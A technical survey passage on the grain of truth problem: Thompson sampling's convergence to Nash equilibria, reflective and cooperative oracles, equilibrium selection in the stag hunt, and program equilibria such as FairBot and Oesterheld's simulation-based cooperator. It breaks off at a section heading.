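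If the weights sum to an unknown number below 1, as in the usual simplicity prior, the machine cannot compute how much weight it has yet to find, and an attempt to draw an environment may never finish. The oracle filled a similar gap in the mixture strategy ζ, but there only the predictions mattered. Thompson sampling needs a weight for every environment, and if the oracle completed each weight separately, the weights might not sum to 1. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 solves both problems, because a program that approximates them from below can then compute how much weight remains.

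Another difficulty is that a strategy chooses each action from the history alone, which doesn't record which environment the agent last drew. The machine can use the agent's actions since that draw as evidence of which environment it was. It multiplies each environment's posterior weight at the last draw by the probability that the best strategy for that environment would have taken those actions. It then rescales the results and uses them to choose the next action. For example, if the agent with the lever has pressed the button since its last draw, it must have drawn the trap, so it presses the button again.

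### Convergence to equilibrium

Both papers on the grain of truth problem prove the following theorem. Suppose several players use oracle-computable strategies that are asymptotically optimal in mean for the class of all oracle-computable environments. Then, in every computable multi-agent game and for every ε > 0, the probability that any given player is playing an ε-best response tends to 1. With finitely many players, the probability that they are all doing so at once also tends to 1, and when they are, their strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

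The players can be in a single, infinitely long game in which no situation ever repeats. They can have different priors and learning methods. They also don't have to know that other players exist, since their hypotheses are programs that take actions as input and return percepts. If the shared oracle is limit-computable, Thompson samplers that satisfy the theorem are limit-computable too.

Most of the proof concerns a single Thompson sampler in its true environment, μ.

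- The posterior weights settle down as the agent learns. The weight of μ stays above zero, and almost all the weight ends up on finitely many environments, which we can call the survivors.
- The survivors come to agree about what the agent will see, given how it actually behaves. This is the same kind of merging as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.
- The agent's actual behavior includes drawing any survivor and carrying out its best strategy. If every survivor has a weight of at least w, and two of them disagree by d about the outcome of one of these strategies, they disagree by at least w²d about the agent's actual future. The weight is squared because one horizon may include parts of two stretches, so the agent may have to draw the same survivor twice.
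- Since the disagreement about the actual future tends to zero, the survivors also come to agree about the outcomes of one another's best strategies.

Let ρ be the environment that the agent draws at some late time, and let μ be the true environment. Suppose that the value of each environment's best strategy differs by at most δ between ρ and μ. Then the best strategy for μ is worth at most δ more in μ than in ρ. In ρ it can't beat the best strategy for ρ, which is worth at most δ less in μ than in ρ. So the agent loses at most 2δ by acting as if ρ were true. It may never find out which surviving environment is the true one, but when δ is small this hardly affects what it earns.

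With several players, each player's hypotheses include its own subjective environment, because the game and the other players' strategies are all computable with the same oracle. This holds even though the other players are learning, because a learning rule is a fixed rule from histories to action probabilities and so can be part of a fixed environment. The single-agent result then applies to each player separately.

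### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Leike and colleagues consider a general rate unlikely without further assumptions, because the class of environments is so large. They also show that Thompson sampling doesn't meet the stricter standard in which the gap almost surely tends to zero. In their example, a safe action always pays ½, while a two-step detour pays nothing but might start to pay more later. The agent can never rule this out, so it never stops checking. After the first step of a detour, it would do better to turn back, but it is committed to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, each check therefore produces a gap of at least 0.045.

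An ε-best response may also earn very little. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 30 in total and mutual defection 10. Suppose each player thinks the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. Two Bayes-optimal players would both cooperate forever, since the weight on grim trigger is well above the threshold of 1/18. Two Thompson samplers do so only if both draw grim trigger, which happens with probability ¼. Otherwise at least one defects in the first round, and both defect forever after that. Their average total is 15.5, about half what the Bayes-optimal players get. In all four combinations of draws, both players play best responses after the first round, so the outcome is consistent with the theorem.

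The theorem also doesn't protect agents from traps. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because a trap might contain high rewards. Once the agent is caught, all its actions are equally bad, so each counts as optimal. Asymptotic optimality is an odd standard for an agent that discounts the future, since the guarantee concerns only the distant future and the agent cares mostly about the present.

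An asymptotically optimal agent has a stronger guarantee if the environment is recoverable. Roughly, this means that an agent that behaves as badly as possible for t rounds and then switches to the best strategy can expect nearly the same future value as one that behaved well from the start, once t is large. If the discounting also meets some conditions, the asymptotically optimal agent's average reward per round approaches that of the best strategy. Recoverability is very demanding under a fixed discount factor, because the horizon never grows and recovery has to become ever faster. Some other ways of discounting give the agent more time to recover by letting the horizon grow. But other players can make a game unrecoverable even when its rules allow recovery. For example, an opponent that plays grim trigger responds to a single defection by defecting in every later round.

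This equilibrium concerns only what happens in play, unlike the subgame perfect equilibrium that fully informed players can reach with the oracle. Leike and colleagues note that learners generally don't play ε-best responses after histories they never see, and that this is unavoidable because they cannot learn about parts of the game they don't encounter.

BayesExp, an agent due to Tor Lattimore, explores more thoroughly than Thompson sampling. It explores for a whole horizon whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and otherwise takes the Bayes-optimal action. Thompson sampling tries only strategies that are best under some hypothesis, whereas BayesExp explores all the possible environments and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. However, Leike and Hutter observe that BayesExp must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or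 dangerous.

### Kosoy's objections and her alternative

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, regards the convergence theorem as significant progress because it shows the grain of truth problem can be solved. But she objects that Thompson sampling sacrifices many horizons before it converges. She expects that, under some assumptions, tamer exploration would be enough, and that the result could extend to subgame perfect equilibria.

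An example from the Thompson sampling paper shows how much reward an agent can lose by exploring. There are 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99. One of the other 100 always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and gives up 0.01 per round. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 worthless machines on average before it finds the best one. If it commits to each for 44 rounds, it goes about 2,200 rounds without reward and then needs more than 200,000 rounds at the best machine to make up the loss.

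Kosoy also objects to the computing power that the theorem assumes. Real agents cannot use an uncomputable oracle, and even a computable substitute would have to work within strict limits on time and memory. She considers this less serious than her other objections, since a bounded version of the oracle may well exist. She is more concerned that playing against equals is only one case of reasoning about a world more complex than oneself, and it isn't clear that reflective oracles help with any other. If they don't, she thinks it more likely that they are the wrong model than that agents need special machinery for games. She also objects to the assumption that all players share one oracle, which the next section examines.

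Her alternative is to let an agent's hypotheses be incomplete. An agent that cannot simulate its opponent may still notice some regularity in the opponent's behavior. A hypothesis might state, for example, that the second of two bits is always the opposite of the first, without giving any probability for the first. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, so the agent has no single expected utility to maximize and needs another rule for choosing a strategy. Kosoy proposed minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what the agent gets and what it could have got if it had known the true distribution. The agent picks the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

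Suppose the matcher in a single round of Matching Pennies knows nothing about its opponent. If it plays heads with probability s, its regret is 1 − s against an opponent who always plays heads and s against one who always plays tails. Its worst-case regret is smallest when s is ½. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore gives the matcher a reason to flip a fair coin without consulting an oracle, a reason the Bayesian player never had.

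Minimax regret doesn't make the lever safe. If the agent's hypothesis allows the lever to be either good or a trap, never pulling it risks a regret of 5, and so does pulling it at once. Pulling it with probability ½ reduces the largest expected regret to 2.5, but if the lever is a trap, the agent still falls into it half the time. The agent also has to choose its whole strategy in advance, because applying the rule again after each observation can give a different answer. Kosoy hoped to derive convergence to equilibrium from general bounds on regret, but she left the proofs to later work and had no efficient algorithm.

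Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed incomplete hypotheses into infra-Bayesianism. It replaces minimax regret with a rule that maximizes expected utility in the worst case a hypothesis allows. Researchers working on reflective oracles have kept the older method of exploration. The 2025 theorem of Wyeth and colleagues still uses Thompson sampling, so Kosoy's objection to that method applies there too.

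## Which equilibrium the oracle selects, and what sharing one oracle assumes

The convergence theorems assume that every player consults the same reflective oracle. This assumption matters most in games with several equilibria, where the same programs can behave differently with different oracles. In the stag hunt, a standard example, two hunters choose at the same time between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets a payoff of 1. A hunter who chooses hare gets 0.6 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

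### Three solutions to one game

Suppose the hunters are two agents, A and B, that each make one query and take the answer as their action, with 1 for stag and 0 for hare. If the other agent hunts stag with probability s, stag is worth s and hare is worth 0.6. The machine E in the agent's query then outputs 1 with probability ½ + ½(s − 0.6), or 0.2 + 0.5s, which is above ½ exactly when s is above 0.6. There are three solutions:

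| What both agents do | P(E = 1) | Oracle's answer | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hunt stag | 0.7 | Always 1 | 1 |
| Always hunt hare | 0.2 | Always 0 | 0.6 |
| Hunt stag with probability 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 with probability 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agents run the same programs and predict each other correctly in every row. When they both hunt hare, each does so because the oracle correctly reports that stag would give it a lower payoff. Their reasoning can't lead them to switch to stag, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favor any of the rows.

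The row picked by the tree search that approximates an oracle depends on the order in which the search tries candidates. Suppose the agents' two queries come first on its list. If it tries small entries before large ones, it gives both queries the entry 0, and the agents hunt hare. It never has to withdraw these entries, because some reflective oracle has them. If it tries large entries first, the agents hunt stag.

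The order of the queries matters too, and even a query about a machine that takes no part in the hunt can change which equilibrium the search selects. Suppose M is a machine that always does the opposite of agent A, and the query (M, ½) is first in the list. A search that tries large entries first now gives this query the entry 1, which is correct only if A hunts hare, so both agents hunt hare. A search that tries small entries first gives it the entry 0, which rules out hare, and then gives A's query the smaller remaining value, 0.6.

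### Two agents with different oracles

If A has an oracle with the stag solution and B has one with the hare solution, A hunts stag and gets 0, while B hunts hare and gets 0.6. A's oracle predicted that B would certainly hunt stag, and B's oracle predicted that A would certainly hunt hare. Both predictions are wrong, although each agent made the best choice given its prediction. The mismatch hurts B too, since it could have got 1 by hunting stag too.

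Both oracles still meet the definition, which only requires an oracle to be right about machines that use that same oracle. A's oracle has the correct text of B's program, but its answers describe what that program would do with A's oracle, so knowing an opponent's source code is not enough to predict what it will do.

The agents can use two separate devices with the same table of answer probabilities, because calls to the oracle are independent. Alternatively, each oracle could answer queries about machines that use the other one. The two sets of answers would then have to be consistent with each other, so together they would form a single fixed point, and the agents' situation would still match one of the three rows.

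In some games, a mismatch between the players' oracles is harmless. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, so every reflective oracle gives the players the same answers. More generally, when two players have exactly opposed interests, any equilibrium strategy for one forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Unlike players in the stag hunt, two such players can therefore use different oracles and still play an equilibrium.

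If A and B play repeatedly and learn, experience may correct the mistake. An ordinary program can carry out the strategy of always hunting hare, so the strategy is in the oracle-computable class for every reflective oracle, and a learner can come to predict it. Wyeth and colleagues write that their convergence results should still hold for an environment that doesn't use an oracle, as long as it is in the class. But B may be learning too. Its strategy then depends on its own oracle, and a machine with A's oracle may be unable to carry it out. If so, A has no grain of truth, and the theorems don't apply.

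A could also treat B's oracle as unknown. If A assigns probability r to B having the stag oracle, and expects B to follow it, A should hunt stag when r is above 0.6. But B may be doing the same calculation about A, so A has to know what B believes about A's oracle, what B thinks A believes about B's, and so on. This is the original regress again, and a reflective oracle could end it only if the agents shared one.

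### What could justify a common oracle

Kosoy objects to assuming a common oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues also find the assumption hard to justify. They ask whether human beliefs might have the grain of truth property, and think the existence of limit-computable oracles makes this "at least distantly plausible". People should treat one another as having roughly equal computing power, and because that power is limited, any chain of "she thinks that I think" must end. A reflective oracle is one model of how it ends, but two people could each end the chain reasonably and still reach different conclusions, as A and B do.

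The suggestion that seems easiest to defend concerns an agent that predicts itself. An ordinary planning agent assumes that it will take the best action at every later step, so it has to search a huge tree of possible futures. Self-AIXI, which Hutter and others proposed in 2023, instead predicts its own later actions as it might predict someone else's. It has one mixture over environments and another over strategies, and it picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will later act as the second mixture predicts. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning programs that train a model on the results of a search that takes a lot of computation, then use the model to guide later choices.

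Self-AIXI has its own grain of truth problem. Its strategy depends on its mixture over strategies, and that mixture should include the strategy it follows. The original proposal assumed a class with this property but didn't construct one. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the oracle-computable class has it, if the agent uses the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment. Since only one agent is involved, its oracle doesn't have to agree with any other agent's.

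They also suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture or subagents within one mind might share an oracle. A culture does settle some coordination games, such as which side of the road to drive on. But a reflective oracle has an answer for every game that a program can describe, while a culture has conventions for only a few, and those are of little use with a stranger from another culture. Subagents are a better case because, unlike agents that different people built separately, they have a common designer who can give them all the same approximate oracle. They would then at least agree with one another, even where the approximation is poor.

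### Choosing the oracle that suits the players best

Even if all players share an oracle, it may select an equilibrium that is bad for them. At a MIRIx workshop at Stanford in May 2015, Taylor and others looked for counterparts to the stricter kinds of equilibrium that game theorists use to rule out implausible solutions. In a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, roughly, each player's action has to remain best when every player has a tiny chance of acting at random. This condition rules out none of the three solutions to the stag hunt. For example, if B hunts hare 99% of the time, hunting stag is worth 0.01 to A and hunting hare is worth 0.6, so the solution in which both hunt hare survives.

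In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposed a more direct rule, developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. We choose a reflective oracle that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other reflective oracle would make some player better off without making another worse off. In the stag hunt, this rule selects the solution where both agents hunt stag.

The selection rule only chooses between fixed points, so it cannot help agents that always play a best response in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. An earlier post, *Reflective Oracles and Superationality*, asked whether agents with an oracle could do better than Nash equilibria. *Cooperative Oracles* shows that they can if they use a different decision rule. Suppose each player cooperates with the same probability as the other, which a machine can do by sampling from the other's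 completed output. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is then a fixed point, and the cooperative oracle picks the one where both always cooperate.

The *Cooperative Oracles* post on bargaining extends this to players who disagree about what is fair. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. Each must have an acceptable response to anything the others do, and these responses must meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, which then guarantees that some outcome is acceptable to everyone. The procedure picks a Pareto optimum among those outcomes.

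Take a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each.

- If each player objects only to getting less than the other, the outcomes acceptable to both are those where they cooperate equally often. The procedure selects full cooperation.
- Suppose each player thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it lowers what it will let the other have by 0.1. The best outcome acceptable to both gives each a payoff u with u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), which is about 0.77. Their incompatible demands cost them about a quarter of the possible gains.
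- If one player always cooperates and the other objects only to getting less, the second player may cooperate with any probability. All these outcomes are Pareto optimal, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

Players could also avoid depending on the choice of oracle by being slightly generous. If each cooperates with a probability 0.01 higher than the other's, up to a maximum of 1, full cooperation is the only fixed point. But such a player cooperates 1% of the time with someone who always defects, and loses 0.01 per round. According to a comment on the bargaining post, the whole idea grew out of attempts to find a program that cooperates with itself under every reflective oracle and is never exploited even slightly, or to prove that no such program exists.

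### Whose preferences count

A single oracle serves every machine, so a Pareto optimum must account for every machine's preferences. For any machine with a utility function, there is another with the opposite one. Any change of oracle that benefits the first harms the second, so every reflective oracle is Pareto optimal.

Garrabrant answers this by considering the players in stages. One player depends on another if its program queries the oracle about the other, directly or through a chain of queries. The procedure starts with a group of players who depend only on one another, chooses a Pareto optimum for them, and fixes their behavior. Then it moves on to players who depend on that group. Suppose a spectator wants the hunters, A and B, to catch nothing. The hunters don't depend on the spectator, so the procedure settles on stag before it considers the spectator's preferences.

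*Cooperative Oracles* calls this a "clunky syntactic notion" of dependence. A comment on the *Cooperative Oracles* post about these staged optima gives a simple example that defeats it. A third player wants two others to do badly in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but also has to give one of them an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility. Everyone now depends on everyone else. Interests are still exactly opposed overall, so any outcome where the two players cooperate equally often counts as optimal, including mutual defection. Garrabrant agreed with the objection and said they had not found a way to deal with it.

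With infinitely many players, a staged optimum may not exist. Suppose the players are numbered by all the integers, positive and negative, and each wants to output 1 as often as possible. Each must output 1 half as often as the player before it, unless that player never does, in which case it may choose any probability. A positive probability would have to double at each step back, so it would eventually exceed 1. In every fixed point, therefore, all the players before a certain one never output 1, and some of them could always do better. For this reason, the post also accepts limits of staged optima. In one such limit for this example, no player ever outputs 1, although every player would prefer something else.

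The proofs select a combination of strategies, but we still have to find a reflective oracle that makes the programs play it. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* (2018) reports a way to do this only when each player's strategy changes continuously with the others' behavior, whereas a best response jumps from one action to another. For A and B, we can fix the oracle's answers to their queries at the stag solution, but this doesn't solve the problem for players with other programs.

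In the post's example of what goes wrong, player A flips a fair coin, and player B makes the query (A, ½) up to twice. B makes move 1 if both answers are 1, move 2 if only the first is 1, and move 3 if the first is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the three moves have probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x. For x = ½ these are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and for x = 1 they are 1, 0 and 0. The strategy halfway between these two has probabilities 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25, but no value of x produces it. B's possible responses therefore don't form a convex set, so Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply.

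Garrabrant stopped the series because a coauthor was turning it into a formal paper. When a reader asked years later whether the paper existed, he replied that he didn't intend to return to the subject.

*Distributed Cooperation* describes how players might reach a Pareto optimum by themselves. The procedure divides the combinations of mixed strategies into small cells. In each round, players change their strategies to rule out the remaining cells they like least, along with some randomly assigned cells that others have already rejected. The post proves that they can always continue until one cell is left. However, it compares cells by the payoffs at their centers, and a commenter noticed that this can hide large gains. Suppose three players get payoffs of 2, 2 and 3 at one center and 100, 100 and 2.9999999 at another. The first can count as Pareto optimal even if a point very close to the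 second gives them 100, 100 and 3. The post's author accepted this and proposed a weaker goal, an outcome where no alternative would make every player better off by more than a small amount. In the stag hunt, that would still rule out everyone hunting hare.

### Drawing all the answers together

Averaging two reflective oracles doesn't generally give another reflective oracle. If we average the stag oracle with the hare oracle, each agent gets the answer 1 half the time. Hunting stag is then worth only 0.5, so an answer of 1 is wrong. The average fails because the agents' answers are independent, so half the time one agent hunts stag alone and gets nothing. If a single coin flip determined both answers, the agents would always choose the same animal.

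In *A Correlated Analogue of Reflective Oracles*, Taylor develops this idea with an oracle that draws its answers to all queries at once from a joint probability distribution. Each answer must be correct conditional on the oracle having given it. Suppose one fair coin flip determines whether both agents hear "stag" or both hear "hare". An agent that hears "stag" knows that the other heard it too, so it expects 1 from stag. An agent that hears "hare" expects 0 from stag and 0.6 from hare. Both follow the answer, and each gets 0.8 on average. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and Taylor shows that in any finite game these distributions correspond exactly to the correlated equilibria.

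She also proves that such a distribution always exists for the machines she considers, and that any weighted average of two such distributions is also one. A follow-up, *Finding Reflective Oracle Distributions Using a Kakutani Map*, proves that the set of solutions varies almost continuously with the game's payoffs and the players' policies. This might let players reason about how changing their own policy would affect the equilibrium, which is difficult with an ordinary reflective oracle because the equilibrium can change abruptly.

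In exchange, Taylor has to restrict self-reference. A machine's query may not depend on the oracle's answer to that same query, which excludes the liar. The liar always outputs 0 when the oracle answers 1, so that answer is wrong whenever the oracle gives it, even if the oracle randomizes. The rule also seems to exclude the program Q, which builds the mixture strategy by querying the oracle about itself. The construction covers only a finite set of machines that provably halt, although Taylor thinks it could be extended.

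The correlated version doesn't settle which equilibrium the agents play. It allows all three solutions of the stag hunt and every average of them. It does make good solutions easier to find. Let a be the probability that both agents hear "stag", b that only A does, c that only B does, and d that neither does. A has no reason to disobey if

a ≥ 0.6(a + b) and 0.6(c + d) ≥ c,

and the conditions for B are the same with b and c exchanged. These are all linear, so a standard method called linear programming can find the solution with the highest total payoff, which is a = 1.

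In a talk on *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2011), Jiang and Leyton-Brown list this tractability among the advantages of correlated equilibria, along with the fact that natural learning methods converge to them. Players who learn this way don't need an oracle to coordinate, because they can all react to the same history, but they may still coordinate on hare. Taylor conjectures that approximate versions of her oracle for a finite set of queries can also be found in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

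### Agents with limited computing power

Real agents would have to use an approximation, and they couldn't tell from the tree search when its current answers are close to the oracle's. Two agents running the same search could disagree if they stopped at different levels, since the search may later discard an answer that one of them has already used.

For a single finite game, agents could skip the search and calculate an equilibrium, but this is also hard in general. Computer scientists have proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, even with two players, and they take this as strong evidence that no algorithm is fast on every game. A and B's game is small enough to solve by hand, but two correct calculations can produce different equilibria, and more computing power wouldn't fix that.

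*Resource limited reflective oracles* describes computable oracles that cover only machines that finish within a time limit. Its author says the theorems took about two hours' work. The author expects that such an oracle could support a reflective version of AIXItl, a variant of AIXI that limits the length and running time of its programs, but doesn't construct that version. The stag hunt should keep all three solutions even with a time limit, because the hunters' programs are short.

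*Bounded Oracle Induction* uses a bounded reflective oracle to rebuild logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Logical induction treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. It finds these prices with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a special case of Kakutani's theorem, which reflective oracles rely on. In the usual version, each trader is a program that outputs a trading rule, but with the bounded oracle the program and its rule are the same thing.

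Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, drop the assumption that a rational agent can carry out every relevant computation. Their agents face a long series of decisions, which may include games against one another. Roughly, an agent has to keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to get high rewards, and follow those that yield the rewards they predict. These agents need no common oracle. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games, meaning a result that many different outcomes are possible in the long run, so their agents too can settle on different equilibria of the same game.

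## Mutual prediction without an oracle: reading source code and proving theorems

Nobody can build a reflective oracle, and causal agents with access to one would defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Ordinary programs can cooperate in that game if they can read each other's source code. The diagonal argument doesn't rule out such programs, because none of them predicts every possible opponent.

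### Programs that compare code

In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term in *Program equilibrium*, building on von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that one can read and compare with other files.

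With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Consider the program "If the opponent's code is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect," which can obtain its own text by Kleene's theorem. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who deviated gets at most 1, so the two copies form a program equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces this program back to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

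The causal agents defect because they hold the opponent's behavior fixed. Players in a program game choose programs, and the opponent's program reads that choice before it acts. Submitting the copy-checking program therefore causes an identical opponent to cooperate. An evidential decision theorist may also cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but there its choice is only evidence of the copy's choice and doesn't cause it. The copy-checking program doesn't maximize anything when it runs. If it did, it would defect as soon as it recognized its copy, and so would the copy.

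Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. A program equilibrium can produce any combination of payoffs that the players could reach by randomizing independently, as long as each gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest the others can hold it to when it makes its best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time, which gives them 1.8 and 3.4 respectively. The first player accepts this because the other's program defects against any program except the agreed one. The second player could cooperate as little as a third of the time. Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible but also increases the number of equilibria.

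Reading the other player's source code gives neither player an advantage in Matching Pennies, because each can still guarantee itself an even chance of winning by submitting a program that flips a fair coin.

Tennenholtz's programs had no loops, so they always halted. Fortnow (2008) allowed general programs and reduced the players' payoffs according to how long their programs ran.

Comparing code is fast, but the equilibrium it supports is fragile. Two such programs defect against each other if one has an extra space or a comment, or if it words the same rule as "If the codes differ, defect; otherwise cooperate." Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but programmers who work separately are unlikely to write the same one. Looser checks of the text are easy to exploit. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview by Filan (2026), Oesterheld recalls an early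 tournament where some programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. The paper's program FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if one exists and otherwise defects.

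Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that two FairBots cooperate, even though they seem to face the old regress because each has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it. The theorem states that if the axioms prove "If P is provable, then P", then they prove P.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks. If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then "If P is provable, then P" amounts to the claim that the axioms are consistent. Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

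The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence. Assume that the axioms prove "If P is provable, then P", and let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then P."

1. Suppose S is provable. A proof of S can be checked mechanically, so the axioms also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S itself gives a proof of P.
2. So if S is provable, P is provable. By the assumption, P is then true.
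3. Steps 1 and 2 establish "If S is provable, then P", which is S. They use only reasoning that the axioms can reproduce, so S is provable.
4. By step 1, P is provable too.

Let A and B be two FairBots, possibly written by different people in different ways, and let P be the statement "A and B both cooperate."

1. If P is provable, then it is provable that B cooperates. A's search finds that proof, so A cooperates.
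2. For the same reason, B cooperates.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the two programs' code, so the axioms prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
5. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Neither program has to run the other, and their source code doesn't have to match. They can also use different axioms, as long as one set proves everything the other does and the weaker set can prove this.

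A player can't exploit FairBot by submitting a different program. To get 4, that program would have to defect while FairBot cooperates, but FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates. If the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists for a program that defects against FairBot.

The good outcome depends on the programmers having chosen to search for proofs of cooperation. Suppose both programs instead look for a proof that the opponent defects, defect if they find one, and otherwise cooperate. The same five steps, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", show that they both defect.

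This dependence differs from dependence on a reflective oracle, which can give several consistent answers about the truth-teller. By Löb's theorem, the corresponding sentence "This sentence is provable" must be true. Barasz and colleagues use a general theorem that such self-referential conditions have a unique solution. For programs that act only on what is provable, the code therefore determines the outcome, and no oracle has to choose between equilibria. In games with several good outcomes, though, programmers still have to decide which one their programs should try to prove, and Barasz and colleagues don't say how the programmers could agree.

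FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot defects against such a program. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. For the second proof, it may also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because without this assumption it could not prove that a program like FairBot fails to find a proof.

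PrudentBot needs the extra test to tell FairBot from an unconditional cooperator. A program that provably cooperates with FairBot makes FairBot provably cooperate in return, so such a program can't distinguish the two by looking only at how the opponent treats it. The test works because FairBot defects against a defector, while an unconditional cooperator still cooperates. But no program does best against every opponent, since for any program there is an opponent that cooperates with all programs except that one.

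FairBot as described isn't quite a program, because no program can decide whether a statement has a proof. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two such programs still cooperate if both length limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. The search may be too slow to be practical, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives nearly 10¹⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 characters. Proofs are also hard to find when the opponent is a large neural network, because a reader can learn little about its behavior from its code.

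### Simulation with a random stop

A program can avoid proofs by running its opponent and copying what it does, but two such programs would run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solved this by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result.

When two copies meet, A may run B, which may run A again, and so on. Each run has probability ε of ending the chain. With ε = 0.05, each player's program halts after an average of 20 program runs, including its own, and needs more than 100 only about 0.6% of the time. The last run cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players are certain to cooperate.

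Suppose instead that one player submits a program that defects with probability d. A simulated run of it gets the same input as the real one, so it can't tell that it is a simulation and also defects with probability d. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)d. With these payoffs, a player gets 3 if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. The deviating player's expected payoff is

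3(1 − (1 − ε)d) + d = 3 − (2 − 3ε)d.

An unconditional defector has d = 1 and gets 1 + 3ε, or 1.15 when ε is 0.05. Defecting brings no gain as long as ε is at most ⅔, the limit Oesterheld gives in his 2022 note. A smaller ε reduces a defector's payoff but lengthens the chain of simulations, which has an average length of 1/ε. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could recognize such a chain and draw its length at random without running it.

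The random stop also selects an equilibrium. With a reflective oracle, two programs that copied each other's probability of cooperating could share any value. Here the shared probability c must satisfy c = ε + (1 − ε)c, whose only solution is c = 1. Slight generosity had the same effect on players with an oracle.

The table compares each program's expected payoff against four opponents, with ε = 0.05.

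| Program | What it needs | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten version of itself | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy checker | The opponent's text | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | The opponent's text, a proof system and a long search | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | The same as FairBot | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's program | A way to run the opponent's program | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
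| Causal agent | A shared reflective oracle | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

It isn't obvious that a program should exploit unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues point out that one could describe a cold virus as cooperating with its host by not mutating into something worse, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. Oesterheld replies that a strategic opponent may have made its program look naive on purpose. The opponent may have chosen at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with unconditional cooperators, in which case a program that exploits the first would lose the cooperation of the second.

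Players don't have to use the same method either. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that FairBot, PrudentBot and his own program all cooperate with one another, although the copy checker cooperates with none of them. Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so its code shows that it will cooperate if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the program will. So if the program's cooperation is provable, the program cooperates, and by Löb's theorem its cooperation is provable. PrudentBot needs a small change, because Oesterheld's program sometimes cooperates with a defector. With ε = 0.05, PrudentBot must accept an opponent that defects against defectors only 95% of the time. Agents with different reflective oracles had no similar guarantee of cooperation.

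### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

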